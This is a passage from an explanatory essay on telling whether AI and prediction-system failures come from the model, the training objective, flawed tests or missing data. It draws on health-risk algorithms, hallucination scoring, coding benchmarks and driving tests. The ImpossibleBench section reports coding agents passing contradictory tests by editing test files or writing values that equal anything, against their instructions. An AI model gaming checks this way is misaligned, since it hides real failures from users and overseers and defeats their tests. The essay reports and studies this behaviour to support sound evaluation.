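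The most direct test would be to retrain a model without the suspect data, such as the ink marks in the skin-lesion classifier's training images, and see whether the shared error disappears. Comparing finished models can show that their errors coincide more than chance or difficulty would predict, but usually not which shared factor is responsible.

### Choosing a replacement that gives a stronger test

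A repeated failure is good evidence that the harness is at fault only if a new model would probably have avoided a failure the old model caused. Let s be the probability that the new model repeats a failure the old model caused. Suppose the engineer thinks that a wrong offer is equally likely to come from the old model or the harness, and that a harness fault would produce it with any model. If the new model makes the same wrong offer, the probability that the harness is at fault rises from 50% to 1/(1 + s). This is 91% if s is 0.1, 67% if s is 0.5, and 53% if s is 0.9.

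Measured correlations give a rough idea of s. If two models have failure rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation ρ, then, as Gorbett and colleagues set out, they fail together with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Dividing this by p₁ gives the share of the old model's failures that the new one repeats. If the old model fails on 10% of cases, three possible replacements compare as follows:

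| Replacement | Failure rate | Error correlation | Old failures repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model from another supplier | 10% | 0.42 | 48% |
| Weaker, less similar model | 30% | 0.07 | 40% |
| Equally good, less similar model | 10% | 0.07 | 16% |

The failure rates are invented, but the correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The paper found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers and only 0.07 between leading models and openly available ones. Although 0.07 is close to independence, the weaker model is hardly a better test, because it fails so often that it still fails on many of the same cases. The best replacement is at least as accurate as the old model and makes different mistakes. Such models may be hard to find, because accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

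Trying several models does less to rule out a model fault than one might expect. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers, and every model failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail only 2.3%. The estimate is uncertain with so few problems, and some of the 17 may reflect mistakes in the reference answers or the automatic grading. But the result shows that dozens of models can fail on the same case, so a failure that persists through five swaps may still be a model fault.

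The retailer could run a stronger test by having an ordinary program, not a language model, count 30 days from the delivery date. The program was not trained on text, so it cannot have learned to miscount as the language models do. If the assistant takes its deadlines from this program and the wrong offers continue at the same rate, miscounting alone was not causing many of them. Littlewood and Miller recommended this kind of deliberate difference in method.

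If the engineer wants to replace the whole model, it is better to test for the suspected flaw than to assume that another supplier's model lacks it. The engineer could write a few hundred date questions with known answers, including many that cross the end of a month, and put them to each candidate outside the harness. A model that answers them all correctly probably lacks the flaw, so if it still makes the same wrong offers, the engineer has much better grounds for looking for another cause. If every candidate miscounts the days in this test, swapping models cannot rule out the old model as the cause.

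## When the objective is at fault

Models with no flaw in common can fail in the same way if people train or score them for the wrong thing. The furniture retailer scores its assistant by counting chats that end without a handover, which favours refund offers. A replacement model that scores better may make more wrong offers, so the retailer could try several suppliers without finding the cause.

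The retailer can test the objective by changing only the target and keeping the model, the data and the training method the same. It could tune two copies of one model on the same 10,000 past chats, rewarding one copy for avoiding handovers and the other for following the returns policy. If the first copy makes wrong offers in 2% of new refund chats and the second in 0.2%, the old target was causing most of the failures. The retailer should train several copies on each target to allow for chance differences between them. It also has to judge every copy by the same measure, here the rate of wrong offers, because each will probably look better on its own target.

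The test is easier to run when the objective is a written rule, such as one that forbids a driverless car to impede buses, because the developer can change the rule without retraining anything.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. One widely used product scored patients by how much they were predicted to cost rather than how ill they were predicted to be. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that, among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

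Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample included 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

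At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed the same pattern, and Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

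However, the software treated the two groups almost equally when predicting cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The scores could be fair on cost but unfair on illness because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests several reasons for this gap, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

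A more accurate cost predictor would not have helped. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,200. A perfect cost predictor would give exactly these figures and rank the first patient higher, even though both are equally ill. Better training can remove errors in the cost estimates, but it would leave the $1,800 gap because the patients' costs really do differ by that amount.

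Changing supplier would probably not have helped either, because a hospital would probably have ended up with another algorithm that predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

The researchers then swapped the target themselves. They trained three predictors in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each predictor gave the highest scores:

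| Target | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

With the same data and method, changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, so the target made the difference. The experiment doesn't show which target is right. A hospital that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients would do better with the cost predictor. But Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the programmes that use these predictions don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises.

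The make-up of the group is only an indirect measure of the failure, which was that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it measured this directly in its own data on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same, but changed the prediction target from cost to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of the remaining excess may come from the cost still in the index.

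Doctors made the final decision on many admissions, but they corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores.

When the paper came out in October 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better target for a future version. The case has become a standard example of a badly chosen target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) cites it as the reason to ask whether a prediction target properly represents patients' needs. Testing the target may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify which of the same three targets was least biased.

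### Grading that rewards guesses

If ordinary tests encourage language models to guess, as Kalai and colleagues argue, changing the scoring should reduce the guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its average score for answering is

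p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

An answer's average score is positive only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should say "I don't know". An answer with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. In ordinary grading, t is 0.

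The scoring rule can also determine which model a developer keeps. Suppose two models correctly answer the same 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. Ordinary grading, which counts only correct answers, puts the guessing model ahead by 64 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the cautious model leads by 60 to 28. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

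Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with real models on 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model's usual answers with those it gave under a simple check: the model answered twice, compared the two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The published scores imply these results:

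| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. But it also lowered the share of right answers for all four models, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it in every case, but would adopt it in every case if each wrong answer lost a point. The experiment shows how ordinary grading could preserve guessing, but because nobody retrained the models, it doesn't show how much of their guessing was caused by such grading.

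Ordinary grading may encourage guessing, but the table also contains evidence that it doesn't force every model to guess. Without the check, Gemini left about 1% of the questions unanswered and Claude about 33%, although their makers compete on many of the same benchmarks. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o declined more often when its confidence was low, even without instructions about a threshold.

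A model swap can therefore reduce wrong answers even while the benchmarks stay the same. In an example from the 2026 paper, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the same questions, but it answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. OpenAI may have changed its training targets between the two models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the objective.

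False answers begin before grading has any effect. According to Kalai and colleagues' own analysis, a model that has only learned to predict text will make up answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument about grading explains why later training doesn't remove these errors, even though it could teach the model to say "I don't know".

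### Changing the reward during training

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, came close to changing only the training objective of a language model. They trained copies of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. The copies differed only in the penalty for a wrong answer, except that the copy with no penalty also had slightly different training settings.

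With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5 points, it got fewer than 2% wrong and declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything, so it gave no wrong answers but was useless.

Training a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics produced a similar pattern. A penalty of 1 point reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer a third of the problems. These results are strong evidence that the objective caused many of the wrong answers, since the same model gave far fewer when the reward changed.

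*TruthRL* (2025) also found that rewarding only right answers nearly eliminated abstention, while a reward that distinguished abstentions from wrong answers preserved it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that small models with about 4 billion parameters can match leading models at judging how likely their answers are to be right. A company whose assistant guesses too much may therefore gain more from a different training objective than from a larger model.

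Changing the objective does not always work. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same method failed on open-ended questions because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for the training to reinforce it. *KARL* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model to decline questions before it has learned to answer them correctly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives such training failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

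Stating the new objective in the prompt takes less work than retraining, but it may have less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically still declined to answer less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. In a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but without the check all four still scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points. The two tests used different models, and Kalai and colleagues asked about obscure facts, where gaps in a model's knowledge may be easier for it to detect. If a failure persists after a new instruction, the objective from training may still be causing it.

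### Tests that contradict the task

Developers often judge coding agents by whether their programs pass a set of automatic tests. If a test is wrong, an agent can pass it only by departing from what the user asked for. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this conflict on purpose by altering the tests for 103 programming problems and 349 software repair tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one problem, the correct count was 2, but the altered test required 3.

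Agents were instructed to follow the description, report any flawed tests and leave those tests unchanged. They could see the tests, and usually had several attempts with feedback. An honest agent should pass none of these tasks, so the pass rate measures how often an agent put the tests ahead of its instructions. To make sure the repair tasks were impossible, the researchers removed any in which the original correct solution or the unmodified code passed the altered tests.

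The rates varied widely by model and by kind of task. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one altered value, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. GPT-5 passed 54% of another version of these tasks, which contained two tests that contradicted each other. GPT-4.1 passed that version only 13 times across two harnesses, or about 2% if it tried each task once in each. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the programming problems with one altered value.

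More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, perhaps because they were better at finding ways to pass. GPT-5, for example, once created a type of value that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. But the newer Claude models passed less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so greater ability does not always make the problem worse.

The instructions also made a large difference. GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of programming problems with contradictory tests under two looser prompts. One of these prompts asked the agent to pass all the tests, which arguably made passing them the right thing to do, but the other asked only for a program that matched the description. Under the strictest prompt, which told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. The wording did not significantly change scores on the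 original, solvable problems, so ordinary testing would not have revealed this effect.

On the repair tasks, stricter wording helped less, lowering GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for a human then reduced GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.1 usually passed by editing the tests, so making the test files read-only worked particularly well for it. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which would still work with read-only files. So the same bad incentive can require different safeguards for different models.

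A company that replaced GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 on tasks like these would have seen the failures almost disappear, and might have wrongly concluded that its tests were correct. Correct tests would not make an agent choose between passing them and following the description. These failures happen only when the test is bad and the model tries to pass it instead of following the description, so repairing the test or changing the model could prevent them. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

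### Evidence against an objective diagnosis

If the failure rate stays the same after the objective changes, that is evidence that the objective is not the cause, but only if the model learned the new objective. The developer can check this by seeing whether the model's score on the new objective rose during training. On the open-ended medical questions, the model would fail this check, because the training never taught it to say "I don't know".

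The new target must also lack the old one's fault. Suppose the retailer stops rewarding chats that avoid a handover and starts rewarding high customer ratings. Customers tend to like refunds, including ones the policy doesn't allow, so wrong offers may continue. That wouldn't show that the old objective was harmless. Similarly, the hospital's avoidable-cost target still measured cost, and the highest-risk group it identified contained fewer Black patients than the group chosen by chronic conditions.

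Wide variation in failure rates among models with the same target is also evidence that the objective isn't the whole explanation. If ten models are equally good at avoiding handovers and three of them rarely make wrong offers, the target can't require wrong offers. The models compared must do equally well on the target, because a model may avoid wrong offers by being bad at ending chats. The evidence is also weaker when the models come from different suppliers, who rarely disclose what they rewarded in training. Claude may have declined more questions than Gemini because Anthropic trained it on a different target, or because it responded differently to a similar one.

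A company that can't retrain its model can still test the score it uses to choose between versions. The retailer could run five versions of its prompt on the same chats and rank them once by handovers avoided and once by correct offers. If the version that avoids the most handovers also makes the most wrong offers, the retailer's score favors the wrong prompt and will probably do so with the next model too.

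## When the test or the data is at fault

A company can choose the right objective and still measure it badly. Suppose the furniture retailer scores its assistant on 500 saved refund chats, but the answer key is wrong for 80 of them because its author counted the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. An assistant that follows the policy perfectly will appear to fail 16% of the chats.

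Faulty items hide a new model's improvement, as a faulty harness does. If the old model also fails 5% of the sound chats, a new model that halves those failures lowers the measured rate only from 20.2% to 18.1%. But a faulty key is easier to fix than a faulty harness, because the retailer can correct the key and rescore the saved answers without running either model again.

### Finding faulty test items

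Reading every item in a large test takes a lot of work, so auditors usually start with the ones that strong models fail. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 items are faulty, and several strong models all fail 40 of those and 20 of the sound ones. Two-thirds of the 60 shared failures are then faulty, compared with 5% of the whole test. But models from different makers often make the same mistakes. If they all fail 80 of the sound items instead of 20, only a third of the shared failures are faulty. Auditors can therefore use agreement among models to choose which items to read first, but they still have to read each one to determine whether it is faulty.

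OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks, and an agent's repairs are checked with tests it cannot see. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

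In 49 of the 82, the tests required some detail of the original programmer's solution. One task was to make a drawing tool recognise Python's type hints, and its tests failed any solution that lacked a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Three experts had already reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks in 2024 to remove such faults, leaving the 500.

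The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that could pass none of them would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the test may have caused part of that slowdown. Yet some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included when the Django project had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the published fix or details of the description for at least some tasks. A new model can therefore lower the measured failure rate on a faulty test because its training data included the answers, without being any better at the work.

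Liu and Han's comparison of coding agents used the 45 hardest tasks from the same benchmark. If faulty tasks are more common among the hard ones, some of the failures that remained after their swaps may have been impossible for any combination of model and harness to avoid.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole benchmark in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

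Leading models nevertheless passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks they passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Memorised answers could explain some of these passes, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this weakness as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Faulty tests can therefore hide failures as well as create them, and an audit of failed tasks alone will miss the hidden ones.

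### What remains after the faulty items are gone

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90–95%, because they assume the remaining errors are mostly caused by faults in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested that assumption on fifteen older benchmarks. They gave 3,662 questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 662 questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise unusable, and corrected the answers to 26 more. Of the removed questions, 352 came from one benchmark of questions about photographs. In the other fourteen, they removed or corrected 336 of 3,062 questions, or 11%.

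The researchers called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks and counted the models' errors again. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the average model made 18.8 errors on 300 questions before the cleaning and 4.3 after it. Faulty questions had caused more than half of the errors on eight of the fourteen benchmarks.

On other tests, the models were at fault for most of the errors. Faulty questions caused only 5% of the errors in high-school mathematics and 10% in a test of what pronouns refer to. One question from the pronoun test describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" was. The answer is the coffee. Most of the models got this wrong even though the question is sound, so widespread failure doesn't prove that a question is faulty.

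The method also misses questions where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because nobody reads them. Reviewers make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their mathematics questions with an earlier audit and found one disagreement, where the earlier reviewer had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

To check whether a test item or the models are at fault, a company can ask one or more experts to solve the item without seeing the answer key or the models' answers. If an expert agrees with the models and not the key, the key is probably wrong. If two experts give different answers and each can defend their own, the item is ambiguous. If the experts agree with the key, the models are at fault, however many of them failed. The company should mix in items that the models passed, so that the experts don't know which ones the models failed. It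 should then rescore both models on the corrected test.

### When the test requires names the model was not given

It is sometimes unclear whether an item is faulty. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn English descriptions into TLA+, a language for specifying exactly how a computer system should behave. A program called TLC then checked every state the specified system could reach against properties listed in a configuration file, which the models did not see. Claude Opus 4.5 got 16 of 100 specifications right, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10, and GPT-5 got 4.

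The paper classifies 174 of the 270 failures as configuration binding, meaning that the model wrote valid TLA+ but its names did not match those in the configuration file, so TLC could not run the check. In one task, to specify a 12-hour clock, the model's rule for advancing the hour was correct, but it named the main formula `Spec` and the configuration file used `HC`. The name `HC` does not appear in the published description of the clock, and the prompt required the models to include a `Spec`. The model had also added a constant that the file did not set, which alone would have stopped the check.

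All three models failed in the same category on 30 of the 100 specifications, and in 29 of those the category was configuration binding. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that the specification drives failure as much as the model does. The overlap is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because configuration binding failures were so common that many were likely to coincide by chance. They occurred in 71 of GPT-5's attempts, 61 of Claude's and 42 of Gemini's. If these had been independent, all three models would have failed this way on about 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.42 = 18% of the specifications. The observed 29% is higher, so some specifications do seem to make this failure more likely.

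Gemini's figure is lower largely because it wrote invalid TLA+ more often, so fewer of its attempts reached the name check. Among valid attempts, the names failed to match in 80% of GPT-5's, 70% of Claude's and 67% of Gemini's. Changing the model therefore made little difference to this failure.

Bisharat and colleagues also gave the models the names of the constants and properties. The share of correct specifications across the three models rose from 10.0% to 18.7%, and each model improved. This is good evidence that missing names caused some of the failures, although 244 of the 300 new attempts still failed. They argue that the English descriptions were not to blame, partly because at least one model succeeded on 19 of the 100 specifications. That shows those 19 descriptions were good enough, but it is little evidence about the other 81.

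Whether this is a fault of the test depends on what the test is for. If a company's other software relies on fixed names, it can't use a specification with different ones. The fault is then in the interface between the model and the rest of the system, and the company should put the names in the prompt. If a researcher wants to know whether models can specify a clock, marking correct logic wrong because of a name is a fault of the test. In both cases, supplying the names and running the same models again shows which failures were due to the missing names. The failures that remain are better candidates for model faults.

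The test was also sometimes too lenient. Of the 30 specifications that passed without the names, nine described a system that never left its starting state, and for another nine the test checked only that values had the right types. A stricter grader would have passed only 12.

### A driving test that hardly needs cameras

A test can have a correct answer for every item and still be unable to detect a change in one part of the system. Researchers often test driving software on recorded drives. The software receives the camera images and the car's speed, and proposes a path for the next few seconds. The usual score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. This is called open-loop testing because the proposed path never affects what happens next.

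Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, matched the scores of camera-based planners on the widely used nuScenes recordings with a simple network that received no images. It used only data such as the car's speed and past path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, then removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it, and got similar results. They also fed blank images and false speeds to VAD, a leading planner that uses both cameras and speed:

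| Planner | Average distance from human's path | Predicted collisions | Predicted crossings of the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD told half its real speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Simple network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

When VAD was given blank images, it could no longer detect any objects, yet its planned path was on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. The distance changed so little mainly because 73.9% of the recordings show the car driving straight ahead, where its current speed and direction are usually enough to predict the next three seconds. An engineer who replaced VAD's vision component with a much better one would probably have seen little change in this distance too, and might have concluded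 that vision was not the problem.

The choice of measure mattered as well. Li and colleagues added the last column, which counts how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. By that measure, blank images made VAD's result worse by half. They also added map perception to their own simple planner. The average distance between its paths and the human driver's rose from 0.52 to 0.96 metres, but its paths crossed the road edge less often, 2.60% of the time instead of 3.71%. The new measure has a weakness, because a planner working from a speed of zero plans to stay put and so rarely leaves the road.

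The fault lies partly in the planner and partly in the test. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) found that the error of one planner, VAD, rose by more than 800% when it received a speed of zero, while a planner designed to rely less on speed was affected much less. Both planners could use speed as a shortcut, but VAD depended on it more.

Later benchmarks made the shortcut less useful. *NAVSIM* (2024) removed the scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. This cut that strategy's score from 79% to 22%, while the human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%. NAVSIM also replaced distance from the human's path with a score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. A planner that knew only the car's own motion and its route scored 65.6 out of 100, while four planners with cameras scored 83.4 to 84.0.

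Sensor input now raised the score by about 18 points, so the test could detect the loss of perception. But the four planners, despite their very different designs, scored within 0.6 points of each other, about as much as one of them varied when retrained with a different seed. Swapping one for another would still have looked pointless, even though there was room for improvement: the winner of a competition on the benchmark later scored 91.3.

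In NAVSIM's first version, a planner's choices did not affect what it saw next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version, which adds synthetic views for a follow-up stage. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that these views depend on how the planner behaved in the first stage. In Bench2Drive, a fully closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car along 220 short routes while other road users react to it.

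Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from these tests. Across seven planners, the old distance measure had no significant correlation with the Bench2Drive score. Across eight planners, the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception, SafeDrive, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, probably because it drove so cautiously that it lost points for being slow. Eight planners are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the NAVSIM score is a much better guide to Bench2Drive results than the old distance measure.

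Disabling a component on purpose shows whether a test can detect problems with it. If replacing the images with blank ones barely changes the score, an unchanged score after swapping the vision component is no evidence about that component. The retailer could run the same check by giving its assistant false delivery dates. If the measured failure rate stays at 2%, the test chats hardly depend on dates, and the retailer needs chats that do. If the rate jumps, the test can detect bad date handling, and an unchanged rate after a model swap is stronger evidence.

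### Outcomes that the data do not determine

Sometimes the test is sound but the model lacks the information it needs. Suppose two of the retailer's customers write the same message about a scratched table. One customer's table arrived scratched, and the other customer scratched theirs while moving it. If the assistant sees only the messages, no model can tell the two claims apart. A harness that leaves out a recorded fact causes the same problem, but here nobody recorded the fact.

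The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much better methods could improve predictions from the same data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams used data from a long-running study of children and their families to predict six outcomes. The organisers scored the predictions against outcomes they had withheld for some of the families. The teams' methods ranged from models based on earlier social research to machine learning on large numbers of variables, yet the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. For each outcome, the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

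Ordinary accuracy would have made the predictions look much better. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that three of the outcomes were yes-or-no events, and that one of them, eviction, had happened to only 6% of families in the training data. Someone who predicted "no eviction" for every family would be right about 94% of the time without having learned anything about them. The challenge instead scored predictions by how much they improved on a simple average. According to the reanalysis, even these scores are hard to compare across outcomes, because the events were not equally common and the benchmark predicted some better than others.

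The outcomes may have been predictable even though the teams made similar errors. All 160 teams trained on the same families, so every team would have missed a pattern too rare to show up in that sample. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irreducible error from learning error. Irreducible error remains even for the best possible predictor, because families with the same recorded data have different outcomes. Learning error arises when a model has not found the best prediction that the data allow.

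Suppose a share p of the families with identical records suffer an eviction, and a model gives each of them a probability q. Its average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is irreducible error and the second is learning error. If p is 0.2 and the model predicts 0.3, the error is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. A perfect replacement model would predict 0.2 and still have an error of 0.16. More families in the training data could help a model get closer to 0.2, but reducing the 0.16 would require new information about each family.

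Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out what the predictions had missed. Interviews can reveal events or circumstances that a survey did not record, and so suggest what information might improve the predictions. They cannot show how much it would improve them, because a detail that explains one family's history in hindsight may not predict anything for others. Some causes also occur after the data are collected. If a parent loses a job because an employer closes two years after the last survey, a better survey would probably not have predicted the job loss.

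A company can look for irreducible error by comparing cases with nearly identical inputs. If their outcomes often differ, no model that sees only those inputs can do well. *As good as it gets?* uses this idea to estimate the lowest average error that any model could achieve on a given dataset. The estimate assumes that a predictor must treat very similar cases similarly. This approach is difficult when a dataset records thousands of facts about each family, because few families match closely and someone has to decide which differences matter.

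Two experiments can support the comparison. First, the company can train the model on more cases. If the error keeps falling, the model still has something to learn from the existing kinds of information. If the error levels off, and very different methods reach about the same level, new information is a better investment than a new model. The company can then add one new kind of information, keep the method the same, and see whether the error falls. For example, the retailer could ask for a photograph taken at delivery.

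*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, a 2025 study, shows why the kind of data matters. It reports that language models predicted these outcomes from essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958 about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The essays may contain information that survey answers leave out. But the study differed from the Fragile Families Challenge in its model, data, people and outcomes, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would have done better in the Challenge. Testing that would require giving a current model the Challenge's records and scoring it on the same held-back families.

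## Driver-assistance crashes across suppliers, hardware and manufacturers

Road crashes are harder to interpret than laboratory tests because several things usually change between one crash and the next. Autopilot, a partial driving automation system from the US carmaker Tesla, controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla has changed its sensors, computers and software several times, but in 2016, 2019 and 2023 Teslas drove into the sides of trucks crossing the road. The cause may be how Tesla let people use the system, but the newer cars may also have shared a weakness with the older ones.

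### Three crashes with crossing trucks

On 7 May 2016, a Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. The car's driver did not brake or steer, and neither Autopilot nor the emergency braking system responded to the truck.

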